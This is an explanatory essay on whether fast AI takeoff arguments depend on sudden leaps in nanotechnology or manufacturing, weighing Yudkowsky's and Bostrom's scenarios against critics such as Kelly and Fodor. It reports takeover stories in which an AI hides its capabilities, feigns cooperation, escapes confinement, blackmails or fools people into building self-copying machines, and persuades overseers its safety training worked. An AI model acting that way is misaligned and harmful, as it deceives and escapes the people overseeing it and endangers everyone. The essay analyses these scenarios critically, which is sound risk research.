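# Does the case for a fast AI takeoff depend on sudden leaps in nanotechnology, biotechnology or manufacturing?

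## What a fast takeoff is and where other technologies come in

In discussions of AI risk, "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly matching people to far surpassing them, or from playing a small part in the world to dominating it. People who expect a fast takeoff think this could happen in days to months. Some of their best-known arguments that it could end in catastrophe involve the AI inventing a powerful physical technology. The usual candidate is molecular nanotechnology, which refers to proposed machines that build objects by placing atoms or molecules exactly, possibly including copies of themselves. The AI would supposedly invent in days or months what might take human researchers decades or centuries. Critics answer that no field outside AI moves at that speed, so the case for sudden catastrophe fails. Defenders reply either that a superintelligence (an AI far better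 than the best humans at virtually all cognitive work) would move that fast, or that it would not need to.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. People have used "fast takeoff" to mean at least two things, and physical inventions play a different role in each.

### Two ways to time a takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of takeoff in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It is the period between a machine reaching roughly human-level intelligence and its intellect vastly exceeding that of all present humanity combined. According to Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, which lists competing definitions, a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

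Bostrom bases his forecast on an equation that Katja Grace explains in *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). Effort should rise once a machine reaches human level, because success attracts money and people. It should rise much faster after "crossover", the point after which the system itself does most of the work of improving itself. Unless the difficulty rises just as quickly, the result is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and cognitive abilities rise ever faster. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely. Grace did not think the argument held, and considered its most controversial premise to be that growth becomes explosive before crossover, or else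 that crossover is close.

Thorstad (2024) reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that in one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Bostrom's definitions make this a moderate takeoff, although its last few weeks would feel much faster. The LessWrong wiki's entry *AI takeoff* defines a "hard takeoff" more broadly, as one lasting anywhere from minutes to months, and the dispute over nanotechnology mostly concerns this wider range.

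Whatever the cut-off, Bostrom measures the speed of a takeoff only by how quickly intelligence grows. A machine could complete the whole takeoff inside a data centre while every factory and army outside stayed as it was.

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed defining takeoff speed by economic growth instead. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year; otherwise it is fast. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, which models the transition to advanced AI, puts the latest doubling time of world output at 19 years. Davidson recasts Christiano's idea as a ratio between one doubling time and the next, with 4 or more counting as fast and 2 or less as slow. The ratio was below 2 for all five doublings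 since 1913 and between 2 and 3 for the four before them, which include the industrial revolution. A fast takeoff would therefore be a more abrupt acceleration than any in the last nine centuries, though Davidson notes that the arrival of agriculture may have produced a ratio above 4.

Takeoff can be fast by Bostrom's measure and slow by Christiano's, or the reverse. Davidson separates "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff" for this reason. Regulation and safety worries could keep a brilliant AI out of the economy for decades, making capabilities takeoff fast and impact takeoff slow. Or regulation could hold AI's economic effect near zero until a hostile system seized control, making impact takeoff sudden even if capabilities had grown slowly. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, imagines a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought.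 It is far too expensive to transform the economy, so output growth picks up gradually and takeoff is slow by Christiano's measure. But the AI is clever enough to neutralise the people who might have stopped it, and humanity loses control early on.

Kokotajlo also offers a historical parallel. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, yet growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850. A commenter objected that European growth was already unusual by 1700, citing Britain, where the population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, fast by earlier standards, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo conceded that the parallel was weaker support for the essay's argument than it had seemed. The logical point still holds, since the abilities an AI needs to take power may differ from those that raise output,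 and either set could come first.

In the most extreme scenario, a physical invention connects the two clocks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of a sudden takeoff, responded to Christiano's essay line by line in a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He rejected Christiano's description of the fast view, in which growth jumps from 3% a year to 3000% without stopping at 30%. His main forecast is that growth stays at about 5% until everybody dies at once, so anyone watching the growth figures would get no warning and nobody would ever record 3000%. He argues that world output tends to return to its trend whatever happens, but that an event such as an AI building a "nanosystem" could move it off the trend for good. This scenario still counts as fast by Christiano's definition, because an AI that consumed the solar system in a few days would have doubled output within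 the year.

In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI took over all their scientists' intellectual work. On the classic fast view, progress in these fields stays close to the old rate while AI improves itself in software, and then they advance by centuries within months, weeks or days. On the view that Cotra labels slow, the feedback loop also needs machines to take over the physical work behind AI, so the world becomes unrecognisable over some years. Many sceptics expect only a modest speed-up, or none. Cotra thinks the size of this speed-up underlies a huge range of disagreements about AI risk. It is also the quantity most directly at issue in the argument over whether a fast takeoff depends on sudden leaps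 in other technologies.

### Four steps to catastrophe

The argument for a sudden takeover has four steps.

1. AI abilities rise quickly.
2. Those abilities become physical power.
3. That power defeats human resistance.
4. The AI keeps running afterwards.

Any of them may involve a technological leap, meaning a new physical technology developed in a small fraction of the time human researchers would need.

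The rise in AI's abilities would depend on physical technology if better software alone could not improve AI enough. The AI or its makers would then need to get much faster chips or far more electricity quickly. People who expect an explosion in software alone think better software would be enough, and that physical technology would barely change until AI was already superhuman.

Nanotechnology usually enters the argument as a way for an AI to turn its ability into physical power, as in Bostrom's takeover story. A program on a server can calculate and send messages, but it needs some means of acting on matter. A self-copying machine would quickly provide one. A more ordinary means would be people who do what the AI asks because it pays them or has convinced them. Kokotajlo suggests that a single very smart AI costing a million dollars a day to run might become the power behind a political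 faction long before it was cheap enough to automate ordinary jobs.

Defeating resistance depends on relative strength. Bostrom calls a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others a decisive strategic advantage. Cotra says that if a six-month lead in AI turns into a lead of centuries in weapons, whoever holds it probably has such an advantage. But how large the lead must be depends on how hard people fight. In Kokotajlo's bleaker scenarios they hardly fight at all, because the AI only has to persuade the authorities that its safety training worked and that the people calling for further safeguards are paranoid, which many respected people would presumably already be saying.

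The AI would then have to keep itself running. Data centres use up electricity and spare parts, and people mine, make, deliver and install nearly everything in them. An AI that killed those people would need a replacement for their labour. Cotra's example of a technological leap at this point is an AI that moves itself into self-replicating nanocomputers. A slower option is an industrial explosion, in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. An AI could also leave people alive and working. It would need to survive to keep control, but not to cause a catastrophe. An AI that destroyed humanity and ran out of power a month later would have done no less harm. Few goals would give an AI reason to do that, although Kokotajlo mentions possible exceptions, such as when an AI expects its makers to replace it anyway.

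### Necessary, optional or merely faster

How much of an argument would survive if nanotechnology proved impossible depends on the role nanotechnology plays in it. A leap in nanotechnology might be necessary for a catastrophe, it might be one of several routes to one, or it might only speed up an outcome that would happen anyway.

The first two differ in how probabilities combine. In a conjunctive model, as *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains the term, disaster requires several conditions to hold together, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so disaster is at least as probable as the most probable of them. Kaj Sotala has argued for treating AI risk disjunctively. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), he lists four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage and points out that they are not mutually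 exclusive, since an AI that had gradually gathered a great deal of power might later find a way to become far more powerful.

Whether catastrophe requires a technological leap determines how much risk would remain if the leap were impossible. For illustration, suppose a hostile superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing catastrophe through a leap and an independent 30% chance of causing it without one. The chance that both routes fail is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the total risk is 44%. If someone then proves that the leap cannot happen, the risk falls to 30%. That is a drop of 14 percentage points rather than 20, because in 6% of cases both routes would have worked. If catastrophe instead requires the leap, the total risk is 20%, and the same proof reduces it to zero.

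The two routes probably aren't independent, since an AI clever enough for one is probably clever enough for the other. If the 20% lay entirely inside the 30%, the total would be 30% even before the proof, so the proof would change nothing. If the two never overlapped, the total before the proof would be 50%. As long as there is a second route, 30% remains after the proof, however much the two overlap.

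If the leap only speeds up events, the proof means that a takeover would come later and may be less likely as a result. A takeover might need, for example, three years with existing machines and one month with new ones (these figures are also invented). Without the leap, there would be no fast takeoff to AI dominance. AI could still take over, but people would have three years to notice and respond. Davidson says a slower takeoff would allow, among other things, clear early evidence of danger and time for safety work on similar but weaker systems.

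If the end point is lasting control by the AI, all four steps must succeed, though any one route through a step is enough. An AI might have five ways of beating an army but only one way of keeping its power stations running afterwards. If that one way requires a technological leap, so does the whole plan, however many alternatives there were earlier. Showing that an AI could win a war with existing weapons therefore does not establish that it could keep control without new technology. Nor does ruling out nanotechnology as a weapon rule out a takeover, because the AI might win the war another way.

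### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Critics of leaps usually appeal to bottlenecks. A bottleneck is a slow step that limits the speed of a whole process however fast the other steps become. The formula is short, and computer scientists know it as Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time spent on the part of the job that is accelerated, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. The formula assumes that the parts of the job are done one after another and that the unaccelerated part takes as long as before.

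Even the defenders of a sudden takeoff accept the principle. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates it with a shopping trip that takes two hours on horseback and one hour in the store. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel from 120 minutes to 12, but the hour in the store stays the same, so the trip takes 72 minutes instead of 180. In the formula, p is 2/3 and s is 10, so the whole trip is 1 / (1/3 + 1/15) = 2.5 times faster. Even instant travel would make the trip only three times faster, because the hour in the store would remain. In general, the maximum speedup is 1 / (1 − p).

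Grace gives an example in which p is tiny. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, they would save about 0.05% of their time. Google's next improvement would then arrive about 1.0005 times sooner, which is a feedback loop, but a negligible one. At the other extreme, even an infinite supply of thinking raises world output only about fourfold in Davidson's economic model if the stock of machinery and the level of technology are held fixed.

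The formula sets a demanding standard for invention. Imagine a ten-year research project with nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments and equipment. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in a little over three days, then wait a year. To finish the project in a month, it would also have to cut the waiting to less than a month, under 1/120 of the original ten-year schedule. According to the supplement, the waiting time is not fixed, because a good enough thinker needs fewer tests and can devise quicker ones. How far that is true will differ from one task to another. An AI that could persuade an official in an afternoon, mostly through thought and conversation, might still wait years for a chip factory to be built.

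## The view that a superintelligence would quickly invent a decisive technology

People who expect a superintelligence to invent a decisive technology quickly accept that waiting on the physical world can slow a project down. They think a clever enough AI would first work on eliminating that wait. The best-known version of this idea is in Yudkowsky's "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

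### A fast mind with slow hands

The argument begins with how slow brains are. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second, about half a millionth of the speed of light. Each operation at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, uses over a million times the minimum energy physically needed for a simple step of computation. Yudkowsky concludes that a brain could run a million times faster without being smaller or colder. A mind at that speed would live through a year every 31 seconds.

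Yudkowsky considers it a failure of imagination to assume that a superintelligence would have to wait for people to carry out its instructions, because no law of nature makes physical work proceed at a human pace. Molecules interact in trillionths of a second or less, and the engineer Eric Drexler had analysed molecular arms that would make over a million movements a second. Yudkowsky compares the superintelligence's position to that of a human civilisation locked in a box, able to touch the outside world only through mechanical arms that moved a few thousandths of a millimetre per second. The people inside would use all their ingenuity to find the quickest way to build faster arms outside.

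A fast AI would do the same, according to Yudkowsky, who calls the thing it would want "rapid infrastructure", a means of acting on the world on a large scale in very little time. Molecular nanotechnology fits because its basic operations are quick and because atoms provide a ready supply of precise parts from which it could copy itself. The 2008 chapter sketches one imaginable route to it:

1. The AI learns to design proteins that fold up and do particular jobs.
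2. It emails the matching DNA sequences to laboratories that make such molecules to order, some of which boasted a 72-hour turnaround.
3. It pays, blackmails or fools someone into mixing the contents of the vials that arrive.
4. The proteins form a crude machine that can take further instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker.
5. That machine builds a better one, which builds a better one still, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology.

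Yudkowsky imagines all this taking about a week from the moment the AI can design the proteins. A mind running a million times faster than ours would experience that week as more than 19,000 years. He acknowledges that the route is speculative. He begins the discussion by warning that every detail added to a story makes it less probable, even though people often find the detailed version more convincing. He also admits that an AI with so long to think would probably find something better.

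Nearly all of that week goes to synthesis, delivery and assembly rather than thinking, and the schedule leaves no time to redo a failed batch. If one round of ordering, shipping and mixing took four days, fifty rounds would take 200 days, however fast the AI thought between them. The estimate of a week therefore depends on the AI getting almost everything right the first time.

### Hidden preparation and a sudden strike

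Bostrom's *Superintelligence* places the same kind of invention inside a longer takeover story. After the AI has improved itself enough, it enters a covert phase in which it hides how capable it has become and pretends to be cooperative. If its makers have confined it to an isolated computer, it talks or hacks its way out. It gathers money and computing power, and it may secretly develop a new weapon and put it in place.

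In Bostrom's scenario, the overt phase begins once the AI is strong enough not to need secrecy. It might start with a strike that kills everyone and disables any automated systems that could resist. If the weapon could copy itself, a microscopic stock would be enough, and the AI could spread it around the world beforehand at concentrations too low to detect. An AI that was sure nobody could stop it might not attack people directly, but they would die anyway as it covered the Earth's surface with solar panels, reactors and computing facilities, perhaps within days or weeks.

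Bostrom retells Yudkowsky's mail-order route as an illustration, but dividing the story into a covert phase and an overt phase makes the timetable much less demanding, because only the overt phase has to be sudden. An AI that nobody suspected could spend years on failed experiments, and the catastrophe would still surprise its victims. The AI could continue its research until somebody found it out or a rival AI caught up. If takeoff is measured from human-level AI to AI dominance, a takeover with years of preparation would not be a fast takeoff, though it would give people as little warning as one.

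Bostrom also mentions takeovers that involve no new weapon, in which the AI manipulates politics and financial markets or hacks into existing weapons. He thinks these might be needlessly slow for an AI that could build its own machinery that works at molecular speed.

Yudkowsky returned to the mail-order route in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In this version, the first crude factory leads to "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines that run on sunlight and copy themselves using carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. They spread on the jet stream, hide in people's bloodstreams and use a timer to kill everyone on Earth within the same second. Yudkowsky gives no timetable for the invention here. He claims more generally that a sufficiently capable mind, with even a moderately good channel to the outside world, would easily gain overwhelming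 power that did not depend on human infrastructure. He uses nanotechnology as the example because people have analysed it in some detail.

### Possible and quick are different claims

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the reasoning behind such scenarios in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument reduces to five premises, and the first three are mainly about what is possible.

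One argument for this view is that physics permits far better machines than biology has produced. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond. Engineers have already overtaken living things at some tasks. Aircraft carry loads ten thousand times heavier than the strongest birds can, and transistors switch tens of millions of times faster than neurons. To show how much room may be left, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an artificial red blood cell that Robert Freitas designed in a 1998 publication, a diamond or corundum pressure vessel a thousandth of a millimetre across. Nobody has built one, but on paper it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen to the body as the same volume of real red blood cells.

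The view also assumes that tiny self-copying factories are possible, because cells already are such factories. Some algae are about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, run on sunlight and can double their numbers in less than a day. Their ribosomes follow coded instructions to make an enormous variety of proteins, and proteins can build other materials, such as bone and wood.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that billions of years of evolution could have missed better machines because evolution searches badly. A mutation that improves reproduction by 3%, which is a lot for a mutation, usually dies out. If it survives, it takes an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Evolution is also bad at producing designs that need several changes at once. If a useful combination requires five genes and a tenth of the population carries each one, only one organism in 100,000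 will have all five. The nerve that connects a giraffe's brain to its throat runs down the whole neck, around the main artery from the heart and back up, about fifteen feet in all. The path was direct in fish, and no series of individually useful mutations leads to a shorter one in giraffes.

All three premises could be true and nanotechnology could still be a century away. People knew from birds that flight was possible, but inventors spent centuries failing to build flying machines. An engineer's ability to search faster than evolution doesn't help the argument much either. Yudkowsky and Soares say evolution took two billion years to produce colonies of cells, so a search a million times faster would still take two thousand years.

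Yudkowsky and Soares unintentionally supply another example. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the information in the world's books would fit into a cube about an eighth of a millimetre wide. The storage element of a two-terabyte memory card is still 0.6 millimetres wide and holds about 1/57 as much. Yudkowsky and Soares reasonably admire the prediction, which came before Moore's law, but it also shows that an accurate calculation of what physics permits can be more than sixty years ahead of industry. They acknowledge that sceptics have often been right about technologies taking longer than optimists expected, but think the sceptics have gone wrong by calling things impossible.

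The case for speed must therefore rest on the remaining two premises, that finding the designs mostly takes thinking and that a superintelligence would think thousands of times faster than people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to think at least 10,000 times faster on existing hardware, which would fit a year of thought into about 53 minutes. There is good evidence that AI can do difficult intellectual work quickly. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, which introduces lectures that Christiano gave in 2026, the podcaster Rob Wiblin says AI has already started to automate mathematics. But mathematicians don't have to wait for laboratory work, so progress in mathematics isn't evidence of how much of nanotechnology consists of thinking.

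The AlphaZero example in *AGI Ruin* has the same problem. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed everything people had learned about Go after about a day of playing against itself. It could do that because the rules of Go are completely known and a computer can simulate millions of games. Yudkowsky recognises that nanotechnology is different. Later in the same list, he says that a million failed attempts at building it would be too expensive, so an AI that succeeded would have to carry over abilities it had learned elsewhere. He also thinks the AI would need much less evidence than people do. In the best case, each yes-or-no result eliminates half of the remaining possibilities, so twenty perfectly chosen experiments could pick the right answer out of a million candidates. Real experiments may eliminate far fewer possibilities.

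The premise that invention is mostly thinking is the weakest of the five, and Yudkowsky and Soares present it as their best guess. It would also have to be true to an extreme degree to support the shortest timetables, because the rest of the work would limit the speed. Suppose human researchers would need fifty years to develop molecular nanotechnology and would spend 99% of that time thinking. Even if a superintelligence did the thinking instantly, the other 1% would take six months. Developing the technology in six months would still be a leap, and perhaps soon enough to decide who controls the world. But the 99% is a made-up figure, and nobody knows the real one.

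### What "lower bound" means

Yudkowsky describes the scenario in *AGI Ruin* as a "lower-bound model" of how a powerful AI would kill everyone. The scenario is supposed to show the minimum that such an AI could do. If a human can think of one way for an AI to destroy humanity, a superintelligence should be able to do at least as well, possibly by a method no human has thought of. Yudkowsky therefore isn't predicting that it would use diamondoid bacteria. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a critical essay, quotes the "lower bound" label but introduces the scenario as an account of what the AI will do, which is a stronger claim.

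The diamondoid bacteria scenario sets a minimum for what an AI could do soon only if such bacteria can be made soon, and nobody has made them yet. If they turn out to be impossible, or to require thirty years of experiments, all that remains is a general expectation that a superintelligence would find some other way. That expectation may be correct, but it would no longer have its main example.

This can make the view frustrating to argue with. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that if one path is blocked, the AI chooses another, so a critic can refute one path after another without refuting the claim. The same is true of any claim that some method exists, and it isn't a sign of bad faith. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that all the unworkable aircraft designs of the seventeenth century and earlier did not make aeroplanes impossible. To refute such a claim outright, a critic needs an argument that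 covers every method at once, just as the conservation of energy rules out every perpetual motion machine.

A deadline makes the claim easier to test. A critic could try to show that every route to a powerful new physical technology requires a minimum number of rounds of testing, and that each round takes a minimum amount of time. People could also measure how many experiments successive AI systems need to solve laboratory problems that human teams have solved. Yudkowsky's timetable would look much more plausible if that number kept falling towards one or two, but implausible if it levelled off at half the human figure. The safer claim, that a superintelligence would somehow invent such a technology eventually, offers no comparable prediction, and a defender can't fairly use it to answer an objection to the one-week version.

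In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky also recommends assuming that an AI could do almost anything as a conservative rule for engineers, because an AI that would hurt people if it had magical powers must have a flaw in its design. The rule seems sensible, and civil engineers likewise design bridges for heavier loads than they expect. But it isn't evidence that an AI would actually have such powers. Yudkowsky separately considers large, sudden jumps in intelligence probable, and that opinion needs its own evidence.

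### How soon, and how much depends on it

Other people who expect very rapid invention give longer timetables. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes a forecast by Ajeya Cotra in which a vast population of superhuman AI agents invents technologies radically faster than people could. Cotra thinks that a year or two into this process, the agents will probably have developed things like molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at close to the speed of light. Her forecast also involves a whole civilisation of AIs, which would presumably have far more laboratories and machines than the single program in Yudkowsky's one-week scenario, which sends emails in secret.

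Cotra's other statements are compatible with a slower path. In a Planned Obsolescence essay about AIs that could survive without people, Cotra imagines them starting with robots, mines and chip factories, then "perhaps eventually" running inside microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours. In Wiblin's interview *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy...* (2026), Cotra sees a pretty good chance of something like 10,000 years of progress by 2050, which leaves over two decades for that progress.

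William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. The essay *the future will be weirder than that* estimates that superhuman AI with a hundredfold speedup would need roughly five years to develop molecular nanotechnology and self-replicating space probes, assuming people could do it within 500 years. That estimate holds only if experiments and construction speed up as much as thought does. If 50 of those 500 years were waiting time that the AI could not shorten, the work would take about 55 years.

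According to Epoch AI, many people have thought about how capable AI might become, but almost nobody has worked out how hard particular technologies would be for an AI to develop. It proposes choosing one technology, specifying how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what equipment they have, and then estimating how long they would take to develop it. If such a study showed that a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts, could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then much smarter AIs could do it at least as quickly. That result would be a lower bound of the kind Yudkowsky wants, and a more persuasive one, because critics could check each part. If the study showed that the billion AIs would probably fail, something smarter might still succeed, but defenders would have to say which extra abilities made the difference.

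The most prominent defenders of this view don't think their case depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would most likely work out some technology at least as powerful as nanotechnology, and that a lead of months might then be enough for it to destroy all its competitors. But they say in the nanotechnology supplement that this guess "isn't critical to the argument we make in the book", because they expect humanity to lose even if it is wrong. The takeover scenario in the book doesn't use atomically precise manufacturing. In his lectures, Christiano likewise treats new weapons as one of several advantages that AIs might have, along with hacking, persuasion, drones and robots.

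However, Yudkowsky's scenario depends on a technological leap more than this suggests. Without one, a superintelligence might still defeat humanity with existing technology, but it is much harder to see how it could do so within a week of learning to design proteins, kill everyone in the same second and carry on without any human infrastructure. Those features make the scenario so sudden, and they all depend on the AI inventing something like a self-copying machine almost at once.

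## The view that such inventions cannot come quickly enough

Most critics of the one-week scenario say that a self-copying machine would take years or decades to develop, however clever the developer, because invention needs experiments, equipment and other people as well as thought. Few of them say that such a machine is impossible.

### Intelligence and work

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made this objection in his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, published on The Technium. He quotes a version of Yudkowsky's mail-order route, then says that "not much" would happen the day after a superhuman AI appeared.

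"Thinkism" is Kelly's name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Nobody could work out how cells age just by reading every existing paper and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain enough data. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer model of a cell can run at any speed, but someone still has to check it against real cells, which work at their own pace. Kelly accepts that a superhuman AI would speed up science, but denies only that it would make instant discoveries. The Technium's restatement, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, adds that solving problems also takes imagination, persistence and intuition. A superintelligence would presumably have those, so the serious part of the objection is the need for data.

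*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, argues that a better mind needs less data. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of six by seven pixels, or about 168 bits. But they recognised him only because they already knew what he looked like. An AI with no measurements of nanomachines would be more like someone trying to identify a stranger.

The reply's other argument is that experiments need not take as long as they do now. An AI could run them faster, make them smaller, choose them better and do many at once. One robotic system already tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each.

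Running tests side by side doesn't help when each test depends on the result of the one before. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements. Better tools could shorten the rounds, and better choices could reduce their number. Kelly says experiments on living things take years, months or "at least days". But twenty rounds of three days would take only two months, whether each round contained one experiment or a million, so Kelly's argument doesn't on its own set a useful minimum time for such inventions.

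### Is the argument for speed circular?

In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018), James Fodor accuses Bostrom of circular reasoning because Bostrom's arguments for a fast takeoff, he says, work only if some key part of the takeoff is already fast. Takeoff here means the rise in AI's abilities, so the accusation concerns a stage that comes before any new weapon.

Bostrom suggests that one component of an AI might improve quickly without any visible effect until it crossed a threshold. Fodor replies that this assumes the quick improvement it is supposed to explain. Bostrom also suggests that the gap between a very dull person and Einstein may be tiny on the full scale of possible intelligence, but a small gap could still take a long time to close. An AI that could absorb huge amounts of data might learn a great deal in a few days, but Fodor argues that working out how to build such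 an AI is the slow part.

Bostrom also suggests that an AI might suddenly receive much more hardware, or that a single missing insight might be all that holds it back. Fodor finds both implausible, because developers would already be running a promising system on nearly all the hardware they could get, and human intelligence seems too complicated to depend on one idea. These may be good objections, but they dispute Bostrom's premises and don't show that his reasoning is circular.

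Even where the accusation is fair, it shows only that Bostrom hasn't proved takeoff would be fast. One commenter replied that shorter distances usually take less time to cover, and that AI had recently gone quite quickly from below to above human level at several narrow tasks. Fodor's list also leaves out the feedback loop in which AI does the research that improves AI, which is central to the current case for a fast takeoff.

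Fodor also makes a stronger argument, that even a superintelligence that appeared overnight would almost certainly need new technology to dominate the world. It would have to test prototypes on real materials, organisms or people, and it would need factories, energy, raw materials and permits. Fodor expects this to take many years or even decades. An AI might design advanced construction machines, but it would have to build the first ones with ordinary equipment. Yudkowsky's civilisation in a box has the same problem, since its slow arms must build the faster ones. The two sides disagree about how many generations of equipment the AI would need before it had a machine that could copy itself.

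A commenter named Denkenberger answered that a tiny sample would be enough if it doubled every 100 seconds, and that it could extract uranium from the sea and produce a million nuclear missiles in about two hours. Another commenter checked whether seawater contains enough uranium. It contains about three millionths of a gram per litre, and only 0.72% of that is the kind used in bombs. A bomb containing 40 kilograms of that kind would need nearly two cubic kilometres of seawater, and a million bombs would need about half the Mediterranean, so copying quickly would not be enough. The commenter's own figure was ten times too high. Denkenberger accepted that uranium was a problem and suggested viruses instead.

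### How long inventions have taken

*Contra EY* (2022), named for Yudkowsky's initials, tries to quantify the delay. It compares six projects from a list of famously fast achievements, compiled by Patrick Collison of Stripe, with six technologies that had little earlier research or infrastructure behind them.

| Fast project | Time | New technology | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna's COVID vaccine, from the virus's genetic sequence to the first batch | 45 days | Aeroplanes, from the Wright brothers' first work to mass production | 27 years |
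| *Spirit of St. Louis*, an aircraft | 60 days | LEDs, from experiments to commercial lighting | at least 30 years |
| Apollo 8, from the idea of going to the Moon to the mission | 134 days | Digital photography, until it overtook film on cost and quality | about 30 years |
| P-80 fighter aircraft | 143 days | mRNA vaccines, from first synthesis to mass production | 36 years |
| iPod, from first designs to shops | 290 days | Atomic bomb, from Einstein's theory of relativity to Hiroshima | 40 years |
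| USS *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine | 1,173 days | Submarines, from a working design to one that could sink a warship | 63 years |

*Contra EY* argues that an AI trying to build diamondoid bacteria would be in the Wright brothers' position and would need people to carry out its experiments. The essay therefore predicts that an AI could not rely on robots instead of people for its supplies for at least 30 years.

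The fast projects show how much engineers gain from decades of earlier work, but the 30-year figure is much less reliable. Einstein wasn't trying to build a bomb in 1905, and scientists discovered nuclear fission only in 1938, less than seven years before Hiroshima. The LED and camera figures measure how long a product took to become good or cheap enough for a mass market, a requirement that an AI seeking one working weapon could ignore. The Wright brothers took four years to build their first successful aircraft, and the other 23 years in the aircraft figure passed before anyone mass-produced one.

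Some delays also had little to do with experiments. *Think Twice* notes that the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything needed to make hot-air balloons, yet the first historic flight was in 1783. It also argues that innovation sped up threefold or fourfold during the Second World War, when governments spent heavily and researchers worked with unusual urgency. That estimate is subjective, and work on radar and jet engines began before the war, but money and staff can clearly shorten a project.

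Using these histories to forecast AI would require separating the time spent thinking from the time spent on physical work, which *Contra EY* doesn't do. It does quote an engineering estimate that a batch of new chips takes 14 to 24 weeks to pass through a factory that already has the right machines. Delays like this are better evidence against a one-week timetable than the date of Einstein's paper.

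### Data that nobody has collected

*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* (2023) explains why some experiments may be unavoidable. An AI may learn far more than people do from the same data, but it can't learn from data that doesn't exist. Nobody has built the parts of a non-biological, self-copying nanomachine, so nobody knows exactly how they would interact with each other and their surroundings. An AI would need excellent laboratories that could run carefully specified experiments, build prototypes and report in detail how they failed.

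The essay considers several ways around this. Some complicated machines do work the first time. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board, send the plans to a factory and have a good chance of getting back a working board. But the engineer uses chips that manufacturers have already tested thoroughly, and there is no stock of tested nanomachine parts.

Simulation might replace the tests. Physicists know the relevant laws, but nobody can solve the equations exactly for a large system, so engineers use approximate models and check them by experiment. A commenter replied that some approximations already give fairly accurate results for molecules, and that an AI might invent much better ones. It would need the simulations that take the most computing only for a design's basic parts, and could then treat each part as a simple unit, as circuit designers treat transistors. Another commenter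 quoted Eric Drexler, whose work supports both sides. Engineers built bridges long before anyone could calculate the stresses in them, but they still find the strength of a particular steel by pulling a sample until it breaks.

An AI might also start from living cells, which already copy themselves. The essay argues that the AI would still have to make huge numbers of cells communicate, run complex software and connect to the internet. It would need to do this if it wanted cells to replace its human workers and computers, but a weapon could be much simpler. The essay says there are probably far easier ways to kill everyone, most of which would leave the AI unable to expand.

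Finally, an AI might disguise its experiments as harmless research. According to the essay, this could work in the long run, but unrelated experiments would not soon produce the specific data needed for nanomachines. This is less reassuring if people are already paying for nanotechnology research, because the AI could then collect the data openly.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the same style of argument would have failed in 2008. People told him then that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold, which he considered the hardest step on the route to nanotechnology. He had argued only that a superintelligence could choose proteins that folded in especially predictable ways. AlphaFold 2, an AI far short of superintelligence, later predicted the shapes of biological proteins in general.

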